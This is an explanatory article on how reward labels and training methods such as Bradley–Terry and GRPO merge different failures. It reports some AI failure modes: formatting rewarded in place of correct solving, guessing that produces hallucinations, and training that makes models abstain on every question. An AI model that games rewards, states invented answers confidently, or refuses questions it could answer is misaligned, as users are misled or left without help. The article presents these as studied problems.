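# What reward models lose when different failures share one bad label

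## How a "bad" label becomes a reward

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good work. People, or a program such as a suite of software tests, label examples of the system's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from those labels to give any output a numerical score. Developers then use the scores to train the original system, called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is usually the whole reply; similarly, a robot might respond to a camera image with a motor command. When a program can check every attempt, developers often skip the reward model and use the program's result as the reward.

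Many of these labels are binary, so a chatbot that makes a small mistake in the last line of a sum and one that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug can both get a 0. Whether this does any damage depends on how the training method uses the 0.

### Four kinds of failure

A kind of failure is a class of bad outcomes that differ from others in their cause, consequences or remedy. Four kinds account for most bad outcomes.

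| Failure kind | Chatbot | Program | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Solves the problem correctly, then copies the answer down wrong | Passes 19 of 20 tests | Lifts the cup and sets it down just off the coaster |
| Inefficiency | Takes four pages to give a one-line answer | Returns the right result after an hour instead of a second | Reaches the shelf by a route three times too long |
| Crash | Stops in mid-sentence | Halts with an error on an empty file | Drives into a wall and stalls |
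| Unsafe behaviour | Recommends a lethal dose | Deletes files that belong to someone else | Swings a heavy load over a person's head |

Inefficiency fits a binary label worst, since a slow success passes or fails depending on where somebody set the time limit.

"Near miss" has two meanings that call for opposite treatment. In machine learning it usually means an attempt that almost succeeded, which invites partial credit. *Recycling Failures* (2026), for example, counts a zero-reward solution as a near miss if everything up to its last one, two or three steps is correct. In aviation or medicine, a near miss is an event that almost caused harm, and pass/fail labelling counts it as a success. If a robot delivers the cup after passing a centimetre from a child's face, it gets a reward of 1, and training makes the same path more likely next time. "Close call" is a clearer name for this second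 kind. Grading failures more finely won't identify close calls, because they are labelled as successes.

### Marks on single outputs

The simplest label is a pass or fail for one output. A reward model that learns from such marks is an outcome reward model, and it estimates p, the probability that the output is correct. In the version that scores whole outputs, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

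loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For any failure the first term vanishes and leaves −ln(1 − p). So if the model currently gives 0.3 to both a near miss and a lethal dose, each contributes a loss of 0.36 and each gets the same push towards zero.

The trained model may still score the near miss higher, because near misses look more like correct answers. But a fluent, well-organised answer that contains a lethal dose might also look much like a correct one.

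### Winners and losers

The other common label is a comparison. A labeller sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. The loss for one labelled pair is

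loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the reward model scores the winner 2.0 and the loser 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives the winner an 82% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 18% and the loss 1.70, and the correction would be about four and a half times as strong. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss because, as Lambert notes, only the difference between the scores matters. Pairwise comparisons therefore have no zero point. When both answers are dangerous, one is still labeled the winner, and the label doesn't mark it as unacceptable.

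In paired comparisons, failures merge on the losing side. If a correct answer beats a near miss in one pair and a lethal dose in another, the near miss and the lethal dose are both losers, and no label ranks one above the other. The same thing happens when someone builds the pairs from pass/fail marks, always setting a correct answer against an incorrect one. These pairs have a richer format than the marks but contain the same information.

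Pairwise comparisons, unlike pass/fail marks, can record which of two failures is worse. A labeller who picks the near miss over the lethal dose supplies that order. Some labelling schemes routinely include such comparisons. Lambert describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project had labellers rank four to nine outputs per prompt and then used every pair in the ranking. If only one of four outputs is correct, three of the six pairs compare two failures.

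Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested how much a model can learn from pairs of answers that are both wrong. One task was to find the shortest path through a network. If the right length is 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than a path of length 11. They had language models judge which of two wrong answers was better, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 4,000 of these pairs at a time. With this training, up to 7.0% of answers became correct, and the answers that were still wrong were up to 9.0% less wrong by the paper's measures.

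Judging was the weakest part of the process. The best method agreed with the measures of wrongness 70.9% of the time, but the smaller judges, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, did no better than chance when they compared two answers head to head. Failures can be ranked in principle, but only by a person or model that can tell them apart.

A reward model can also be trained without keeping the outputs in pairs. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) split each pair, marked the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trained an ordinary classifier on the single outputs. This discards which output each loser lost to. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally matched or beat the Bradley–Terry models, which did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

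That is evidence for cruder labels, but the test limits what it shows. Sun and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 500 candidate replies. A reward model can do well at that even if it ranks the worst 400 at random. The order among failures matters when every candidate is a failure, which happens often on hard tasks.

### Equal rewards during training

The last place where failures merge is the training of the policy itself. A popular method for tasks with checkable answers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an extra network to predict how much reward the policy should expect on a given prompt. GRPO has the policy attempt the same prompt several times and uses the average of those attempts as the expectation. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

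advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training runs, gives an example in which four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (also 0.5) gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1.

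The next example is a group with one success and three different failures. The graded rewards on the right are made-up numbers that show what the formula does with them.

| Attempt | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.07 |
| Near miss | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | +0.53 |
| Crash | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Unsafe | 0 | −0.58 | −1.0 | −1.60 |

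Under pass/fail, training pushes the policy away from all three failures equally hard. Under the graded rewards, the push away from the unsafe attempt is by far the strongest, which is presumably what the designer wanted. But the near miss now has a positive advantage, so training reinforces a wrong answer even though the same group contains a right one.

Under pass/fail grading, the penalty for a wrong attempt depends only on the success rate of its group. If a fraction p of the attempts is correct, every wrong attempt gets −√(p/(1 − p)), whatever the mistake. For groups of eight, *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) lists penalties of −0.38 when one attempt is correct and −2.65 when seven are. An answer that gives a lethal dose on a hard question can therefore get a seventh of the penalty that a copying error gets on an easy one.

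Picking a harsher number for "bad" does not help. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but the advantages are identical after the subtraction and division. With three or more distinct rewards, both the order of attempts and the spacing between rewards matter. Raising the near miss in the table from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, changes every advantage but leaves the order unchanged. *Physics-R1* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that finer rewards matter only where they change the order. But it rightly warns that its finer reward reordered wrong answers to physics problems by favouring tidy mathematical formatting, which a model can produce without solving anything, and it recommends the plain binary reward.

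*DAPO* also describes a real case in which two kinds of failure shared one penalty. Its training setup cut off any answer that exceeded a maximum length and by default penalized it like a wrong answer, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. When the team left the cut-off answers out of the update, the model's score on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 30 to 36. Another change brought the score to 38, and adding a penalty that grew gradually with length then raised it to 41.

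### When every attempt gets the same reward

If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. (The formula actually gives 0/0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The group contributes nothing to the update, and neither does a group in which every attempt succeeds. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups".

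How often this happens is simple to work out. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both outcomes as

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a policy solves a task half the time, eight attempts have a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure. That chance falls to 34% at a success rate of 5%, and to 8% at 1%. So a binary reward is most informative on tasks of medium difficulty. It provides little information on the hardest tasks, where the policy mostly fails and could learn only from differences between its failures.

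*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case. Under a pass/fail reward, only 21 of 6,000 answers scored above zero. The answers were in groups of six, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups contained answers with different scores. Some of the answers that scored zero had earned 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88 out of 1 on a detailed list of criteria. Rewards that kept some of that detail were above zero for 62.2% of answers.

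Verma reports a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model. A run can still learn when most of its steps are silent, though. Verma nearly stopped another run, a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, when 70% of its steps showed zero reward, but it was learning steadily from the rest. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to judge image quality, only 15.75% of 20,832 groups were silent.

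One remedy, *DAPO*, leaves the labels unchanged and keeps sampling, discarding every group that is all right or all wrong, until the batch is full of mixed groups. In *MR-IQA-2*, this removed the groups that gave no training signal and improved the results, but it required 1.87 times as many sampled attempts and about 40% more training time per pass through the data. It doesn't recover any distinction between failures, and it discards the groups that contain only failures.

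Finer rewards can produce updates even when every answer in a group is wrong, but those updates may favor something other than correctness. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, half the reward was for correctness and half for following the required format. When gray canvases replaced the images the questions were about, 95–100% of groups were entirely wrong. Yet at the first step, 61–64% of the groups in one of its two sets of questions still produced an update, because some wrong answers were better formatted than others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, likewise found that rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed produced many more distinct reward values but didn't reliably improve final performance.

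### Labels that carry more

A label can carry more information in three main ways. An ordinal label is a mark on an ordered scale whose steps need not be equal, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". It could rank a crash below a near miss and an unsafe act below both, without specifying the size of the gaps. A cardinal label is a number whose differences show how much better or worse one output is than another. For example, an hour of wasted computing might cost $3 and a deleted database $40,000. A multi-attribute label gives one output several marks, such as one each for correctness, speed and harm, so it can record that an answer is fast, correct and dangerous.

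Even when annotators provide such labels, the labels may not affect the policy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that annotators increasingly record how much better one reply is, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not use this information. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

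## Checking whether one bad label loses anything that matters

Giving different failures the same bad label is sometimes sensible, because more detailed labels take time and introduce their own errors. Whether it does harm depends mostly on how much the failures differ in severity and whether different policies produce them in different proportions.

### Two policies and a break-even cost

Suppose a developer must choose between two policies for the same job. Policy A fails on 10% of tasks, always by being slow, and each slow result does 1 unit of harm. Policy B fails on only 2% of tasks. Half of its failures are slow, and the other half are dangerous and do 1,000 units of harm each.

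| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 98% |
| Slow failures | 10% | 1% |
| Dangerous failures | 0% | 1% |
| Expected cost per task | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.01 |

B scores better than A under pass/fail labels, even though B costs about 100 times as much. Training a policy on a pass/fail reward would also move it from A's behaviour towards B's.

To choose between the policies, the developer only needs to know whether a dangerous failure is more than nine times as bad as the other kind. If it is c times as bad, the two policies are equally bad when 0.01 + 0.01c = 0.10, which gives c = 9. A is the better choice for any larger c, whether it is 50 or 50,000.

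A policy's expected harm is its failure rate multiplied by the average harm per failure, and pass/fail labels measure only the failure rate. Policy A fails five times as often as B, so the labels rank the two wrongly if B's average failure does more than five times as much harm as A's. If every policy produces the same mix of failures, the average harm per failure is the same for all of them, and pass/fail labels rank them correctly however bad some of the failures are.

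### A general test for missing information

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general version of this check. Many different rewards usually fit the same labels, even when the labels are unlimited. That ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit lead to the same decision. In symbols, let f(R) be the labels that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the policy that a developer would choose under R. The labels are sufficient if

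f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In the example above, R₁ could give every failure a penalty of 1, and R₂ could give the dangerous ones a penalty of 1,000. Both produce identical pass/fail marks, but R₁ selects policy B and R₂ selects policy A, so the marks aren't enough to choose between the policies. A developer can run this test by writing down two plausible sets of penalties that match the labels and checking whether they select the same policy.

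Ranking the failures helps only partly. The order "success, slow, dangerous" is the same whether the penalty for danger is 2 or 1,000. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited, error-free comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, which can be too little information when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot can take a long route that is always slow, or a shortcut that ends in a collision once in 500 trips. A collision is worse than a delay, but the right route depends on how many delays would be as bad as one collision.

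### What "A is better than B" leaves out

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a similar result for language models. No training method can always find the model the developer likes best if its only data is which of two responses is better.

The proof uses two models that give the same answers to all but two prompts. The first model is better on one of those prompts, and the second is better on the other. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models but give identical labels. Any algorithm must therefore give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them, even if they add more labels of the same kind.

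In the paper's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. The other makes small improvements on two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first model's total gain is 250 times as large.

The theorem matters only if training gives up performance on some prompts to improve it on others. To look for this, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start. A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

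Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to use on which queries, when the model can't pick the ideal strategy every time. They prove that every method that learns only from comparisons does badly on some goal, even with unlimited, error-free data. On that goal, the best achievable policy beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't measure how much a typical project loses.

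The strategies most at risk, such as checking one's work, are those that lose narrowly on most queries and do much better on a few. Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one of which included a recheck of earlier steps. They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human labeller, and it chose the answer without the recheck in a large majority of cases. Each choice is reasonable on its own, since both answers were correct and the chosen one was shorter, but together these choices train the policy to stop checking.

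### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for an amount of money. Their five labellers looked at pairs of chatbot responses and stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. This produced more than 25,000 judgments. Training then fits the difference between two rewards to the stated amount w:

loss = [r(better) − r(worse) − w]²

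The Bradley–Terry loss does not include w. One pair with a high w, 6.34, compared a full answer about data structures with a reply that consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error code. A pair with a w of 0.13 differed mainly in how formally the two replies defined "nuclear family".

The labellers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just picking a winner, which is worth the extra time if the amounts mean something. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% lower mean squared error than one trained with ordinary DPO. So the amounts contain a learnable signal that win/lose labels miss. But the size of the improvement overstates the new method's advantage, because that method was trained on exactly the quantity in the test.

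Better evidence comes from an experiment in which labellers could judge whole models. Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, collected labels on each prompt, and then asked which model the labeller preferred overall. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for win/lose labels. The two methods agreed in 353 cases, so the extra information changed nothing there. In the other 48, training on amounts selected the preferred model 92% of the time and training on win/lose labels did so 33% of the time. (These add up to more than 100% because a tie counts as correct for both.)

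A second experiment replaced human labellers with a reward model that supplied exact differences in value. Training on those differences gave a 50% higher average reward than training on the winner alone, and it did better after 2,000 steps than winner-only training did after 14,000. Human labellers don't supply exact differences, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

The third experiment used the human amounts to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

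| Measure | Win/lose labels | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

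The amounts barely changed how often the chatbot was right, but they shifted its successes from style to substance, as a developer who cares about serious failures would want. The gains are modest, though, and the paper gives no error bars for them. When Whitfill and Slocum varied how closely the policy had to stay to its starting point, the advantage on the amount-weighted measure ranged from 4 to 28 points. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by less than half a point.

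### How far to trust the amounts

The theorem assumes that a single preference, the developer's, defines the best model, but the amounts come from five hired labellers. Their agreement was about 67% on a small set that several of them judged, and only one labeller judged each pair in the training data. Whitfill and Slocum put the labellers on a common scale by dividing each one's amounts by their standard deviation. This corrects for a labeller who gives larger sums for everything, but if one labeller received more dangerous answers than the rest, it would also shrink real differences in harm.

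Money works as a scale only if $5 represents five times as much value as $1 for every labeller and every kind of improvement. That is plausible for a clearer explanation of data structures, but less so for correcting a medical error, since a labeller earning about $15 an hour is not the patient who would take the wrong dose and can't offer more money than they have.

Labellers can also compare gambles to show how much worse one failure is than another. If a labeller finds a certain delay exactly as bad as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a deleted database, then the deleted database is 1,000 times as bad as the delay. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete set of preferences between gambles determines the reward precisely enough to choose a policy. But small probabilities are hard to judge, so these answers would need checking too.

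The labellers also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, for the view that stated and real payments are not very different. Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to real payment of 1.35, with a long tail of much larger ratios. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies, while *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports an average factor of two from 87 studies.

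Overstatement can change the choice between policies only if it is uneven, because doubling every reward leaves every choice unchanged. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias for more valuable products, so stated amounts may exaggerate the gap between small and large improvements. In the two-policy example, even a twofold exaggeration would change the choice only if the true cost of danger were close to the break-even value of 9.

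### Inferring severity from disagreement

Labellers may not need to say how much better one output is than another. The Bradley–Terry model already infers the size of the difference from how often labellers agree, assuming that they make more mistakes when two outputs are close in value. Skalse and colleagues show that if this assumption is exactly right, unlimited comparisons reveal the relative sizes of the differences. Labellers who make mistakes then provide more information than labellers who never do.

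Obvious differences and important ones can produce the same votes. Whitfill and Slocum compare removing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice. Labellers would choose the improved version nearly 100% of the time in both cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of p implies a reward difference of ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. If the spelling correction wins 99% of the time, the medical correction would need a reward difference of about 4,600 to be recorded as 1,000 times as valuable, and labellers would have to make about one mistake in 10^2,000 comparisons. Most datasets contain one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to distinguish a 99% win rate from an 80% one.

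A developer also can't easily check the theory behind the inference. Zhao and colleagues note that another natural version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which an output's chance of winning is proportional to its value, still permits very poor results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that win rates depend not only on an output's value but also on how carefully labellers looked and what they choose by default. A 70% win rate might come from a small difference that every labeller studied or a large one that most skimmed. The paper proves that more comparisons or a larger reward model can't separate these explanations without further assumptions.

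In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what votes cannot reveal when labellers are anonymous and must pick a winner. They describe the opinions behind a vote with three quantities: the average lean towards one output, the lasting disagreement between people, and the share of responses that would have been "neither" or "can't say". Assuming that labellers with no preference pick at random, they find that votes reveal only the average lean.

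An even split, for example, could mean that every labeller is guessing, that half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or that everyone finds both answers unacceptable and picks one because the form requires it. In a 70/30 vote, anywhere from 0 to 60% of the responses could be a hidden "neither".

Two changes to the labelling recover the missing information. The first is to ask some labellers the same question twice, which separates firm preferences from guesses. If half the labellers firmly prefer each side, two different people disagree half the time, but no one disagrees with their own earlier answer. If everyone is guessing, people also disagree with their own earlier answers half the time. The second change is to offer a "neither" option, which measures the third quantity directly. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on synthetic data built to match their assumptions.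 Real labellers might remember their first answer, which would make their opinions look firmer than they are.

A "neither" option is especially useful to a developer worried about merged failures because it can stop a dangerous answer from entering the data as a winner, but it doesn't record how dangerous the answer was.

### When the right order is enough

For some uses, the sizes of the differences are irrelevant. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", which means that for any two outputs it gives the higher score to the one with the higher true reward:

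(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

Suppose a system generates several answers to one prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice as scores of 1,000, 2 and −50. Pass/fail labels can be enough here if at least one answer is good.

This doesn't contradict Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. Unlike choosing among finished answers to one prompt, training a policy involves trade-offs between prompts, because the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts and each update can improve some answers while making others worse.

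Training speed also depends on how widely a reward model's scores are spread, not just on how they rank outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if its scores for the policy's likely outputs are almost equal. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times as long. In the extreme case, a group of attempts all score 0 and the variance is zero. The paper's experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, fit the theory. In some of them, a less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores trained a better policy than the true reward did.

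### When merging does no harm

A single bad label loses nothing that matters if all failures are about equally bad. In a mathematics contest with no partial credit, for example, a wrong sign and a wild guess both score 0, so separate labels would record a distinction that doesn't affect the score.

Merging is also harmless if the policy can learn to avoid every failure. A policy that never fails gets no penalty whether the penalty for a crash is 2 or 2,000, so it is the best policy whatever the penalties are. Avoiding every failure might be possible for a program that sorts lists, but it rarely is for a chatbot that answers open-ended medical questions. When some failures are unavoidable, it matters which kind remains.

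Failures that the policy never produces can also share a label. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that the harm from a reward model's ranking mistakes depends on the policy it trains. A mistake about an output that the policy almost never generates has little effect. A mistake can also have little effect if it scores a bad output above a good one but below the policy's average, because training won't make the bad output more likely. Both conditions can change as the policy learns, so a label that was adequate early in training may fail later.

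### A short audit

A developer can check whether a single bad label does harm with a few hundred failures and a day or two of work. The failures should be a random sample from the current policy, since an older policy may have failed in different ways. Two people then sort them by kind, without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, labels for those kinds would be unreliable, and the kinds need clearer definitions before anyone pays for more labelling.

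The next step is to estimate how bad each kind of failure is. The nearest power of ten is usually precise enough. The numbers below are invented to show what a worrying result looks like.

| Failure kind | Number in 200 | Cost of each | Total cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 120 | 1 | 120 | −0.2 |
| Slow | 60 | 1 | 60 | −0.1 |
| Crash | 18 | 5 | 90 | −1.4 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −0.1 |

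Unsafe failures make up 1% of the sample but account for 88% of the harm. That 1% is only two cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even at the low end, unsafe failures would account for nearly half the harm.

Finding no unsafe failures in a sample of 200 would not show that they are too rare to matter, because their true share could still be up to about 1.5%. Given how much worse they are here than other failures, a share of 0.2% would do more harm than all the others together. Rare and very severe failures therefore need a deliberate search, for example with prompts written to provoke them. Some of the successes are also worth checking for close calls.

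The last column shows whether the reward model distinguishes the kinds of failure despite their shared label. Scores learned from comparisons may not be on the same scale for different prompts, so each score here is relative to the average for its prompt. In this example, the reward model penalizes crashes but scores unsafe answers about the same as slow ones. Two unsafe answers are too few to be sure, so the developer should also score the extra examples from the deliberate search. A simple measure is how often an unsafe answer scores below a near miss to the same prompt. A result near 50% means the scores don't separate unsafe answers from near misses.

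Models trained to sort outputs into "safe" and "unsafe" need particular scrutiny at this step. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, point out that such classifiers tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room between a borderline violation and a severe one. They trained their own model on stricter and looser versions of the same safety rule so that its scores would reflect severity. Rules that a language model had written to be stricter didn't always catch more violations, so the researchers kept a pair of rules only if they could be statistically confident that the stricter one caught over 95% of what the looser one caught. An audit needs similar caution if a language model sorts the failures or ranks them by severity.

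If the serious kinds of failure already score well below the minor ones, richer labels will probably add little. If they don't, the developer can start by adding a few. Zhao and colleagues note that a few numerical judgments, or flags on especially poor responses, can remove most of the worst-case loss from using comparisons alone. The number of judgments required grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In the example above, one extra mark for unsafe answers would cover 88% of the harm and leave the other 198 failures under the existing label.

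## Separating "I don't know" from a wrong answer

The smallest change to a pass/fail label is to add a third category for "I don't know". Most graders give that reply the same 0 as a confident false answer because it doesn't answer the question. But a false answer can do much more harm. A user may act on an invented drug dose, when "I don't know" would have let them look elsewhere.

### Why right/wrong marking rewards guessing

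Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of marking, whatever the model believes about the answer. They argue that this is why hallucinations (plausible false statements) persist after training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a scale from 1 to 10 on which "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with invented facts.

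Guessing is sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, gives the example of programming, where it helps to attempt solutions that might fail. Guesses do more damage when the user can't easily check them.

Artificial Analysis's own test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and scores abstentions as zero. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but its scores imply that it gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. The table derives the remaining figures from the published accuracy, hallucination rate and net scores.

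| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

Claude leads by nine points under right/wrong marking, but Gemini leads by eight on the net score. Gemini moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one.

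A low hallucination rate proves little by itself, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. Earlier in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page, at 1%. The firm's overall index includes both hallucination rate and accuracy, with twice as much weight on accuracy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### The confidence at which answering pays

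Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer cost c, and an abstention earn r_abs. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected reward is q − (1 − q)c. That beats abstaining when

q > (r_abs + c) / (1 + c)

| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question, for example "answer only if you are more than 90% confident". If the penalty is hidden, each developer has to guess a single threshold for the model to use on every question. If it is stated, the same model can adjust how confident it needs to be before answering each question.

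### Three rewards in training

If a model attempts one question eight times, answering wrongly six times and abstaining twice, a right/wrong reward gives all eight attempts 0, so every advantage is 0. If wrong answers get −1 instead and abstentions still get 0, the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so training makes "I don't know" more likely on this question.

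Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For comparison, they trained versions with a two-way reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. These are the CRAG results for the larger model, Llama 3.1, when it could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
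|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the two-way reward got the most answers right and almost never abstained. The model trained with the three-way reward had 3.7 points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-way model was wrong on nearly all of them.

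Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, and concluded that 0 works best. But they judged this by right answers minus wrong answers, which counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the developer, the model trained with 0.5 scores highest, by about two points. The experiment can't show which abstention reward is right, because that depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in use.

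Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, they kept the same three labels, with +1 for right and −1 for wrong, and varied only that reward, across a wider range. They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions and tested them on about 100 more.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen 4B abstains |
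|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's failure to answer in the last row may be close to what the reward calls for, even though it looks like a malfunction. Before training, Granite got 47% of these questions right. If it can't tell which ones it will get right, it should answer everything when the threshold is 37.5% and nothing when the threshold is 65%. Qwen started at 67.5%, so its expected reward for answering was higher.

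The third label also affects training only if the model sometimes abstains. On open-ended mathematics problems, the untrained Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained on these problems. When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", abstention rose to 39% and wrong answers fell to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

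### When the policy stops answering

Abstaining is harder to justify when a model could answer correctly. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. When they trained Llama 3.1 with the same three-way reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, abstention rose within the first few steps while accuracy fell. With a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the model soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped because every reward was equal.

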